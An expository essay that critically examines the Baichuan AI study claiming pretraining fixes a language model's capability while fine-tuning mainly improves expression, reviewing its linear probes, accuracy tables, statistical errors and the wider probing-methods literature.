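# Whether pretraining fixes what a language model can do, judged by probes before and after fine-tuning

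## The training stages, probes and the argument in outline

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers disagree about whether post-training gives a model new abilities or mostly gets it to use abilities it learned in pretraining.

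In *Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations*, Yan, Li and two colleagues at the Chinese company Baichuan AI (2024) argued that pretraining builds a language model's capability and that post-training mainly teaches the model to express it. They marked the answers that the company's models wrote, and also tried to read the right answers directly from the models' internal activity at successive points in training. The accuracy of these internal readings barely changed during post-training, while the written answers got much better. Judging their conclusion requires some background on the training stages, what happens inside a network between prompt and answer, and what such an internal reading consists of.

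### The training stages

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability it assigns to each token xₜ based on the tokens before it. Training maximizes the sum over t of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), averaged over the corpus, in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). This requires no human labelling, because the correct answer at each step is the next token in the text. The pretraining loss is the negative of this sum, averaged per token, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity. At a perplexity of 8, the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a pick among eight equally likely tokens.

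Predicting text well requires a lot of incidental knowledge. A network that has stored the location of Paris will better predict the last word of "The city of Paris is in France". But the pretraining objective rewards plausible continuations, which can be useless to the person asking. When Yan and colleagues gave a late Baichuan base model a multiple-choice question and told it to choose one answer, it continued with more exam questions, starting at number 39. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

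Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Trainers collect prompts with good example answers and continue next-token training on those answers, so the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically follows. The SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3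 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. So a little post-training can change behaviour substantially, though this preference doesn't show whether the small model had gained any ability.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that trainers using RLHF usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. PPO then maximizes, roughly, the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets how strong the penalty is. Because this training is designed to limit how far the model moves, it would be a little surprising if it reorganized the network's internals throughout.

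Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to people's comparisons, without a reward model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) covers both DPO and RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024). It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A correct response earns a fixed reward and an incorrect one earns nothing. RLVR works wherever a program can check answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every prompt in their data had such a check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise could swamp the training signal. Checkers can also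 make mistakes, since incorrect code can pass a thin set of tests. The Baichuan models went through SFT and RLHF but not RLVR, so any conclusion about post-training in general would have to include a method that the study never examined.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative size of the stages. The institute has released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, a short stage for long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR. For the version with 32 billion weights, the base model took about 47 days to train and post-training took about 9. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for 21 more days, on fewer processors, and the model improved further. Pretraining and post-training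 are also less distinct than they used to be. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so an Olmo base model has already been trained on some of the kinds of data that InstructGPT was trained on only in fine-tuning.

### From prompt to answer

Given the prompt "The city of Paris is in", the network first turns each token into a vector, which in models of this kind is a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors (the larger Baichuan model has 60 layers). Each layer adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In early layers, the hidden state at "in" reflects little beyond the word itself. In later layers, it can also encode that the sentence is about a city, that the city is Paris, and that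 the name of a country would fit next.

The final layer, the vocabulary layer, holds one vector for every token the model can produce. It scores each token by multiplying that token's vector and the final hidden state at "in" entry by entry, then adding up the products. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If "France" scores 12 and "Europe" scores 9, "France" is e³, or about 20, times as likely. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

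Yan and colleagues compress all this into two functions. One, f, takes the prompt x to a hidden state c at some chosen layer. The other, g, takes c to the next token y:

x → c → y

The second half of the network, g, is the read-out, the model's own computation that turns what its hidden states encode into an answer. The hidden state could contain everything needed for "France", and the read-out could still produce something else. If a base model continues the exam instead of answering the question, we can't tell from its output alone whether it failed in this way or doesn't encode the answer at all.

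### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a label, such as "this answer is correct", from a model's hidden states. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used an especially simple version in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They ran simple true statements ("The city of Paris is in France") and false ones ("The city of Seattle is in France") through a model and recorded the hidden states at one layer. They then subtracted the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The result, w, is a direction in the space of hidden states that points from false toward true.

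To classify a new statement, the experimenter takes its hidden state h and computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant b that sets the threshold. The statement is classified as true if the result is above zero and false if it is below. Other methods find w by optimization, but they all classify using a weighted sum with a cut-off. Probing doesn't change the language model.

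The probe must be scored on held-out items, meaning examples not used to fit it. With thousands of entries in each hidden state and only a few hundred examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the experimenter assigned the labels by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the fitted examples can therefore be meaningless. Du and colleagues set a harder test by fitting the probe on one dataset and applying it to others, which reveals when a probe relies on some quirk of sentences about cities.

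For multiple-choice questions, the experimenter pairs the question with each option in turn, records a hidden state for each pair and chooses the option that the probe ranks highest. With four options, random guessing is correct 25% of the time.

Much of the appeal of linear probes is their simplicity. A powerful classifier could work out the answer itself from whatever the hidden state retains of the question, so its success would reflect its own ability more than the model's. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which can do much less on its own. It can still contribute to the result, though, because the experimenter fits it to correct answers.

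### The argument

With these pieces in place, the Baichuan argument goes as follows.

1. The accuracy with which a probe picks out correct answers from a model's hidden states measures the model's capability.
2. This accuracy stays roughly level through SFT and RLHF.
3. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the model's written answers approaches the probe's accuracy and does not pass it.

Therefore, post-training mainly changes how well the model expresses its capability, and pretraining mostly fixes the capability itself.

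The level probe accuracy and the rising accuracy of written answers are measurements. On the benchmark CommonsenseQA, for instance, probe accuracy stayed near 77% from the second round of SFT to the end of RLHF, while written accuracy rose from about 55% to 67%. The argument depends mostly on interpreting probe accuracy as a measure of capability. Yan and colleagues also treat probe accuracy as an upper bound on written accuracy, but they compared the two at only a handful of checkpoints, and written accuracy might exceed probe accuracy with more training or a different method.

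The answer affects how developers should test for dangerous abilities. If pretraining fixes capability, they could look for these abilities in the base model, provided their tests can detect abilities that its clumsy answers obscure. If post-training adds capability, a reassuring result on the base model may no longer hold after the next round of fine-tuning. The same question arises when developers try to train a dangerous ability away, because training that changes only expression would hide the ability and leave it there for someone else to bring back. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 result of this sort by Lee and others, who found that DPO training against toxic language left the vectors that promote toxicity in place and taught the model to bypass them. The question also matters for proposals to limit pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*,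 proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards among AI developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing for Anthropic, pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much models improve without a change in perplexity, using 19 reasoning models with public weights. With the base model's perplexity held fixed, scores on a general capabilities index rose about 52% as fast as the frontier of such models. If that carried over to the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov calls "far from given", a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

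People often run the Baichuan argument together with a weaker claim, that pretraining matters most. Pachocki holds something like this, writing that other methods are "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. That could be true even if post-training added a good deal of capability, and it would survive the discovery that probes measure nothing of interest. *Controllable AI* (2026) contains a narrower version, on which SFT elicits and formats capability more than it teaches any. It makes no such claim about reinforcement learning. (The superficial alignment hypothesis, which credits pretraining with almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, is a close relative, but its case doesn't rest on probes.)

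A stronger claim is that post-training can add nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, comes close to this claim when it calls the method "a sculptor, not a source", because training cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Yet the book also credits reinforcement learning with teaching judgment, such as when to search again and when to stop, and holds that no earlier stage can teach this. One clear case of a skill created by post-training would refute the stronger claim. The Baichuan conclusion is harder to refute because it is qualified by "mainly" and "mostly". A critic would have to show that such cases are common, or that unchanged probe results were never good evidence of unchanged capability.

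## The Baichuan study and its two measures of capability

Yan and colleagues presented their study at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They worked at the company that trained the models, so they could test a single model throughout pretraining, SFT and RLHF. They used Baichuan-7B and Baichuan-33B, which have 7 billion and 33 billion weights. Only the smaller model's weights are public, and the post-training results come from the larger one, so outsiders can't rerun them.

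The main tests were multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain science questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA test general knowledge and everyday reasoning, and RACE tests reading comprehension with questions from English exams for Chinese school students. At each checkpoint, the team scored both the probe and the model's written answers on each benchmark. Yan and colleagues call the probe's accuracy the model's cognitive capability and the accuracy of the written answers its expressive capability. Those names are ambitious for test scores, and the plainer terms "probe accuracy" and "written accuracy" make it easier to see what the scores can support.

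### How the probe picks an answer

The probe follows a method that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, developed for reading concepts such as truthfulness out of a network. In the Baichuan version it works like this:

1. Turn each four-choice question into four prompts. Each prompt contains the question and one of the options, and ends with the words "Directly answer correct or wrong:".
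2. Run every prompt through the model and record the hidden state at the last token, at every layer. This is the position from which the model would go on to write "correct" or "wrong".
3. At each layer, find the direction along which the hidden states of the training prompts vary most.
4. Use the correct answers to the training questions to decide which end of that direction means "correct".
5. For each test question, project the four hidden states onto the direction and choose the option that lies furthest toward the "correct" end.
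6. Compute the test accuracy of every layer and report the highest.

Step 3 is principal component analysis (PCA). If c₁, c₂, … are the training hidden states at one layer and c̄ is their average, PCA finds the vector v of length 1 that maximizes the sum over j of (v·(cⱼ − c̄))². PCA doesn't use labels. The prompts share all their wording except the question and the option, and they end by asking for a verdict. The hope is that the biggest remaining difference at the last token, which v should capture, is between options the model is about to call correct and options it is about to call wrong. This depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions (Nguyen and Leng, 2025, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*).

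PCA can also pick out a superficial feature of the sample instead of the thing of interest. Zou and colleagues warn that this happened when they fitted it on a handful of examples, making a small fraction of runs do much worse than average. They arrange the prompts in pairs and apply PCA to the differences between the two hidden states. When two prompts differ only in the thing of interest, the subtraction cancels everything they share. The algorithm that Yan and colleagues print applies PCA to the hidden states themselves and doesn't mention differences. Anyone trying to reproduce the numbers would need to know which method Yan and colleagues used.

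The worked example below uses a question from the paper about which of four technologies was developed most recently. The projections in the example are invented.

| Option | Layer 12 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular telephone (correct) | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| Television | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Refrigerator | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Airplane | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Suppose that on the training questions, correct options tended to project low at layer 12 and high at layer 35. The probe then picks the option with the lowest value at layer 12, television, which is wrong, and the option with the highest value at layer 35, the telephone, which is right. The probe only compares the four options with one another, so it needs no threshold. If layer 12 picks correctly on 62% of the test questions, layer 35 on 78%, and no other layer does better, the model's cognitive capability on this benchmark is 78%.

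Yan and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, but only the direction is found without correct answers. Correct answers determine the sign at each layer and which layer's score is reported. The second use matters more because the layer is chosen using the test questions themselves. For Baichuan-33B, the reported figure is the best of 60 test scores, one per layer, so some of its lead over a typical layer will be luck. Zou and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a layer this way on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They compared the best test layer with a layer chosen on separate questions, for three sizes of LLaMA-2 chat model and three sets of fitting examples. The best test layer scored between 0.2 and 10 points higher, though usually by less than 4.

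Choosing the best layer raises probe accuracy at every checkpoint, so it only slightly weakens the claim that probe accuracy stays level. It weakens the comparison with written answers more, because written answers get no similar boost.

### How the study scores written answers

To measure written accuracy, the experimenters give the model a prompt that shows the question with all four numbered options and ends "Choose only one answer directly." They then grade the model's reply.

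The paper follows the technology question through training. After the third epoch of SFT (an epoch is one pass of fine-tuning), the model's reply contained the facts it needed, but it still chose the wrong answer. It dated television to about 1925, refrigerators to the 1930s and cellular phones to the 1980s, added that airplanes came well before this, and then chose the airplane. After the fourth epoch, it answered "cellular telephone".

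It was also a single random draw. Yan and colleagues list a temperature of 1.2 for generating written answers. The temperature divides the token scores before the softmax, so a value above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. In the earlier Paris example, "France" was about 20 times as likely as "Europe", but at a temperature of 1.2 it is only about 12 times as likely. Similarly, suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 70% and each of three wrong options 10%. It would be right every time if it always produced its most likely option, but only about 63% of the time if sampled at 1.2. Fine-tuning could therefore raise written accuracy, and in that limited sense improve expression, just by giving more probability to the option the model already ranks first.

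The gap between the two accuracies therefore has several possible sources. The probe works on a prompt about one option at a time, while the written answer requires a choice among four. The probe also uses a fitted direction instead of the model's own read-out. Its score comes from the best of 60 layers, while the written answer is one noisy sample. Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to expression. They don't report a closer comparison, which would keep the "correct or wrong" prompt, rank the four options by the probability the model itself gives to "correct", and compare that score with the probe's.

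The researchers also tried a third way of scoring during pretraining. They used lm-evaluation-harness, a standard testing program that picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a base model doesn't have to follow an instruction. The curves had a similar shape to the probe's, with a noticeable gap between them. The base model's failures when writing answers are thus partly failures to follow the format, as the study's thesis would predict, but some of the gap remains even without a required format.

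### The pretraining curves

Early in pretraining, probe accuracy is around 25%, the level of random guessing. It climbs quickly and then flattens at about 2.4 trillion tokens for Baichuan-33B and about 1.5 trillion for Baichuan-7B, which levels off at a lower accuracy. Both models trained on up to 3.2 trillion tokens. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models were nearing their cognitive limits on tasks like these.

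The company's own technical report makes it risky to take that plateau at face value. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 7-billion-weight model was still improving after more than 2.6 trillion tokens. The probe on these benchmarks didn't register whatever improved over the last trillion tokens. This is a problem for the argument, because a measure that can miss gains during pretraining could also miss gains during post-training.

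The study also tracks which layers the probe works best on. With less than a trillion tokens of training, accuracy plotted by layer forms a hump. At 700 billion tokens, for instance, accuracy on ARC-Challenge peaks at layer 26 of 60. By 1.5 trillion tokens the hump has become a plateau that covers roughly the last 30 layers. The paper attributes this to the network's architecture, in which each layer adds an update to a hidden state. If these updates are independent and of similar size, the length of the hidden-state vector grows with the square root of the number of layers L, so each new update changes its direction less. Under these assumptions the cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers is about √(L/(L+1)), or 0.99 at layer 50, where 1 means they point the same way. As a check, the team deleted layer 23 of Baichuan-7B and connected the remaining layers. The model's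 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.16% to 53.98%.

High accuracy in 30 neighbouring layers is therefore closer to one finding than to 30. The similarity between layers also helps the study, because choosing the best of many near-identical layers inflates a score less than choosing the best of 60 unrelated layers.

At the very last layer, however, the base model's probe accuracy on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA drops noticeably, and SFT and RLHF repair the drop. Zou and colleagues saw something similar in LLaMA-2-7B, where accuracy on TruthfulQA often declined in the base model's later layers but held up in the chat version. So post-training does change what a probe can read near the output. The headline measure doesn't capture this because it uses only the best layer's accuracy.

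### The scores during post-training

For the post-training experiments, the team took Baichuan-33B after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and ran four epochs of SFT. Each epoch used a million tokens, far fewer than in pretraining. They then ran RLHF with PPO, starting from the fourth SFT epoch and using a reward model trained on rankings by the company's annotators. Each cell below gives probe accuracy, then written accuracy, in percent.

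| Benchmark | SFT epoch 2 | SFT epoch 3 | SFT epoch 4 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.40 / 81.13 | 92.04 / 84.01 | 92.98 / 88.22 | 92.63 / 87.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.59 / 65.88 | 78.59 / 71.01 | 78.92 / 76.51 | 82.60 / 78.26 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.98 / 54.60 | 76.26 / 55.62 | 77.39 / 65.98 | 77.23 / 66.75 |
| OpenBookQA | 75.20 / 53.51 | 74.80 / 60.00 | 74.00 / 63.53 | 73.20 / 61.52 |
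| RACE | 79.42 / 68.72 | 78.94 / 73.17 | 74.00 / 78.94 | 80.10 / 77.01 |

The results broadly match Yan and colleagues' description. From the second epoch of SFT to the end of PPO, written accuracy rises by 7 to 12 points on every benchmark. Probe accuracy changes by less than a point on three of them, falls by 2 on OpenBookQA and rises by 4 on ARC-Challenge. Nearly all the improvement in written accuracy comes from SFT. PPO raises it by about 2 points on ARC-Challenge and 1 on CommonsenseQA, and lowers it by 2 on OpenBookQA.

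ARC-Challenge fits the pattern less well. Between the last epoch of SFT and the end of PPO, probe accuracy rose by 3.7 points and written accuracy by 1.8. If probe accuracy measures capability, RLHF improved capability more than expression on this benchmark. The rise in probe accuracy is about 11 questions out of 300, so sampling error might explain it, but sampling error might then also explain other small changes in the table.

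A more serious limitation is that the table leaves out the base model and the first epoch, even though behaviour changes most when a base model first goes through SFT. For these five benchmarks, the paper gives the base model's level only in graphs. The table therefore shows only that probe accuracy was fairly level once fine-tuning was well under way, which is not enough to support the argument.

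Yan and colleagues also contradict themselves. They conclude that cognitive capability stays relatively stable through SFT and RLHF, but later write of "a notable increase in cognitive capability" during pretraining and SFT, and call the effect of RLHF ambiguous. They add that the PPO model beats its SFT-only version on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In the table, however, the PPO model beats epoch 4, the checkpoint from which PPO started, only on ARC-Challenge, and is slightly behind on the other two benchmarks. The layer-by-layer discussion may rest on different checkpoints or a different kind of comparison, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

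Accuracy can also stay level while many individual answers change. If fine-tuning turns eight wrong picks in a hundred into right ones and eight right picks into wrong ones, accuracy stays the same. The team measured how often the probe gave different results on the same question at two successive checkpoints. The rate fell steadily through pretraining, jumped when SFT began, fell again, and rose a little after RLHF.

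### Agreement between the probe and the written answers

To show that the two measures are connected, Yan and colleagues compare them question by question. They count a question as consistent if the probe and the written answer are both right or both wrong. Write a for written accuracy and b for probe accuracy. If the two were independent, the expected rate of agreement would be

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

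the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. The text of the paper instead gives 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the chance that at least one of them is right.

Recomputing one row of the paper's table suggests that the error is only in the text. For CommonsenseQA at SFT epoch 2, a is 0.5460 and b is 0.7698. The correct formula gives 0.420 + 0.105, or about 0.525, which matches the table's 0.5248, while the formula in the text gives 0.895. The observed agreement was 60.28%, or 736 of 1,221 questions, where independence predicts about 641. With a standard deviation of about 17 questions, the excess is more than five standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

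In sixteen of the table's twenty rows, the expected agreement matches the value computed from the row's two accuracies to within 0.0001. Two CommonsenseQA rows are off by 0.0005, which hardly matters. The RACE rows for epoch 4 and PPO have larger discrepancies. At epoch 4, the paper lists written accuracy as 78.94% and probe accuracy as 74.00%, so the model's answers beat the supposed upper bound by 5 points. Those accuracies imply an expected agreement of 0.6389, but the table has 0.6563. Accuracies of 77.01% and 78.94% would give 0.6563, and 77.01% appears in the next row as the written accuracy after PPO. Misplaced cells therefore seem likelier than a real breach of the upper bound. Moving them doesn't fix everything, though. The PPO row should give 0.6626 but has 0.6410, and replacing its written accuracy with 74.00% gives 0.6445. These two rows are too unreliable to use as evidence for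 or against the study.

A smaller problem is that the authors put the probability of such agreement by chance consistently below 0.01%, yet their table gives 0.23% for ARC-Challenge and 1.04% for ARC-Easy, both at epoch 2. The ARC-Challenge figure looks too high for agreement more than five standard deviations above chance. The ARC-Easy figure seems to be the probability of that exact count. The usual test is the probability of agreement at least that high, which is about 5%, so the ARC-Easy result is weak evidence of any connection. The question counts are also inconsistent. For example, the statistical test uses 300 ARC-Challenge questions, but the paper elsewhere lists a test set of 1,172.

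None of this overturns the main statistical result, that in most rows the probe and the written answers clearly agree more often than independent guesses would. But Yan and colleagues also suggest that cognitive capability sets an upper boundary for expression, and correlation can't establish that. Two students who have never met will tend to get the same exam questions right because some questions are easier than others, even though neither student's score limits the other's.

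The study's own numbers allow a more direct check. If g is the observed agreement between the two methods and a and b are their accuracies, the share of questions on which both methods are right is (g + a + b − 1)/2. For CommonsenseQA after PPO, this is 56.1%. Written answers were right on 66.75% of questions, so the model wrote the correct answer but the probe missed it on 10.7%, or about 130 questions. The probe missed 22.8% of all questions, so the written answers were correct on nearly half of those it missed. The same calculation gives 37% for OpenBookQA, 40% for ARC-Easy and 44% for ARC-Challenge, compared with about 25% for blind guessing.

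So the model can correctly answer individual questions that the probe gets wrong. The probe's overall score might still be an upper limit on the model's, but that would need a separate argument, and the parent study has a counterexample. LLaMA-2-70B scored 78.5% on CommonsenseQA when Zou and colleagues showed it a few solved examples, while reading its hidden states gave 75.1%.

### The HalluQA classifier

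To explain the gap, Yan and colleagues propose that a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones better in the hidden states than in the space of output tokens, and that f (the mapping from prompt to hidden state) is more efficient than g (the mapping from hidden state to token). They call this a theorem but give no proof. They support it with an experiment on HalluQA, a set of 450 Chinese questions written to provoke false answers (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models*, 2023). One question is what tree grows on the moon. The tempting answer is the osmanthus of Chinese legend, but the correct answer is that no plants have been found there.

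This time the probe always learned from labels. The team fed Baichuan-33B each question paired with a right or wrong answer, took the hidden states from one layer, and fitted a linear support vector machine to them. This is a linear probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For comparison, the model also wrote its own answers to the test questions.

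| | Base model | SFT epoch 2 | SFT epoch 3 | SFT epoch 4 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| Written answers | 0.0607 | 0.493 | 0.509 | 0.513 | 0.563 |

(Some text copies of the paper garble the base-model column and show the classifier at 0.000. On a two-way judgement that would mean being wrong every single time.)

Here the paper reports a result for the base model, and the classifier did as well before any fine-tuning as after all of it. This is the best evidence in the paper's tables that the classifier's performance stays level from the base model to the end of RLHF. The rise from 6% to 56% in written answers is also hard to dismiss.

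But the two rows measure different tasks. The classifier judges a supplied answer, and since HalluQA has as many wrong answers as right ones, random guessing would score about 50%. A model writing its own answers has no such baseline. Cheng and colleagues also kept most of their questions because existing language models had got them wrong in at least three of five attempts, so low written scores partly reflect how they built the dataset. Finally, correct answers to trick questions often reject the premise or point out that the question has no answer, and the classifier may have learned to recognize that style without using any knowledge of the subject.

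The dataset was also small, with 240 items for fitting and 63 for testing, and the 240 fitting items also went into the SFT data. SFT thus gave the model direct practice at writing answers to questions of this kind, which probably helped the second row more than the first. The size of the test set is a little uncertain. With 63 items, accuracy can be 54/63 = 0.857 or 55/63 = 0.873, but not 0.868. Perhaps the team scored question-answer pairs, since there would be more of those.

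### The vocabulary layer

If capability stays put while the answers improve, something in the read-out ought to be changing. Yan and colleagues looked at the vocabulary layer, the last step of the read-out. For each HalluQA prompt x, they averaged the final hidden states of a series of Baichuan-33B checkpoints to get one fixed vector c̄(x). They then fed this same vector through the vocabulary layer W of each checkpoint M:

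d_M(x) = softmax(c̄(x)·W_M).

Since the input is fixed, any difference between two checkpoints' output probabilities comes from their vocabulary layers. The team measured these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged it over prompts, and divided by the number of training tokens between the checkpoints. Per million tokens, the output changed more during SFT and RLHF than late in pretraining. The team infers that SFT in particular strengthens expression through this layer.

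The result depends heavily on dividing by the number of tokens. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the divergence is 0.2 over 200 billion tokens of late pretraining and 0.001 over one million tokens of SFT. Per million tokens, SFT then changes the layer a thousand times as fast, although the total change is 200 times smaller. A fast rate is interesting because it means that a small amount of fine-tuning data has a large effect for its size. But it doesn't show that the change in the vocabulary layer improved the answers. One could test that by putting the fine-tuned model's vocabulary layer on the base model and checking whether its answers got better, but the paper reports no such swap.

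### Better answers without further training

The last group of experiments changed the prompt and not the model's weights. In few-shot prompting, the team put two solved multiple-choice questions in the prompt before the new one. This improved written answers considerably, but for models that had only been pretrained, they were still much less accurate than the probe. Telling the model to think step by step and take a deep breath, because the task was very important for human society, helped less. The few-shot result is good evidence for part of the study's thesis, because two examples can hardly teach a model science or common sense, so most of the gain must come from abilities it already had.

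Yan and colleagues also let the model answer each question eight times and counted it as correct if any of the eight answers was right. Written accuracy then matched probe accuracy, which they take as a hint that the probe marks the upper bound. This test is far too generous for four-choice questions. Picking an option at random eight times yields at least one right answer with probability 1 − (3/4)⁸, or about 90%, which is higher than every probe accuracy in the post-training table except those for ARC-Easy. A model with no knowledge could therefore reach the supposed upper bound by guessing, and with more attempts it would exceed it.

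## What a probe's accuracy shows about capability

The Baichuan argument starts from the premise that probe accuracy measures capability. A high score could be evidence for any of four claims:

1. Encoding: the hidden state contains the label.
2. Extraction: a simple reader can get the label out.
3. Use: the model draws on this information when it answers.
4. Ability: the model can do the task.

A linear probe tests extraction, which is whether a linear classifier can read a piece of information from the model's activations. If it can, the activations encode that information, but this is close to trivial. Testing whether the model uses the information, or what the model is able to do, requires other kinds of experiments. Yan and colleagues define cognitive capability as "the quantity and quality of information conveyed by the neuron output vectors", which sounds like encoding, but they measure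 extraction and draw conclusions about ability.

Finding that a hidden state encodes the correct answer to a prompt shows little about the network, because the prompt already determines that answer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that these networks map different prompts to different hidden states (if the states are exact real numbers), so the states preserve everything in the prompt. Someone who could perfectly decode the hidden state for "Is Paris in France?" could answer the question using their own knowledge of geography, but they could do the same from the prompt without the network. Researchers who use probes therefore usually ask how easily they can extract the label, which in this example is the correct answer.

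### Extraction and its controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked when a probe reads a property from the hidden states and when it learns the task itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

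| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Both probes are about 97% accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorizing. Training ELMo's layers also contributed less to this accuracy than it may seem, since the linear probe still reached 96.3% when Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's basic word vectors.

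Memorization is a fairly minor concern for the main Baichuan probe, which uses the correct answers so little that it can memorize almost nothing. It is a greater concern for the HalluQA classifier, which fits a weight to every entry of the hidden state using only 240 items.

Control tasks have critics. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it's less clear how to build one for whole sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memorizer, whereas real grammar depends on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags for a probe that had done well on another test of selectivity, and questions whether such accuracy comes from the probe alone.

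A bigger problem for the Baichuan study is that testing a probe on random labels doesn't reveal whether it relies on shortcuts. Suppose a probe sorts favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 90% accuracy, and a classifier that only counts words such as "superb" and "dull" also gets 90%. Neither could predict random labels for new reviews, so the probe would look highly selective, but its accuracy would give no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates what high selectivity shows when it takes it to indicate that the hidden states encode the property. A better check is to fit a classifier to the word counts and treat only the probe's accuracy above that baseline as evidence about the hidden states. This matters for any label that can be predicted from vocabulary,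 including authorship. The Baichuan paper reports no such baseline for its HalluQA classifier.

Another approach measures how hard it is to extract the labels from the hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. She sends him the labels, compressed using a probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost none and a prediction with probability 1/2 takes one. Alice must also send the probe. Alternatively, she can send a first block of labels uncompressed. They both fit a probe to that block, Alice uses it to compress the next block, and so on. A probe that needs many weights or many examples makes the message long even if it is accurate in the end.

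With a large probe on ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov got 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags. The message encoding the tags took 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for random tags. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still longer, at 267 kilobits against 163.

By this standard, the Baichuan probe has a very short description. Alice and Bob can each compute the PCA direction from the hidden states, so Alice only has to send the sign (one bit) and the choice among 60 layers (about 6 bits). A probe described in about seven bits can't hold much scientific knowledge. But description length can change while accuracy stays the same, so the study's accuracy scores might not show whether fine-tuning made the right answers easier to extract from a few labelled examples.

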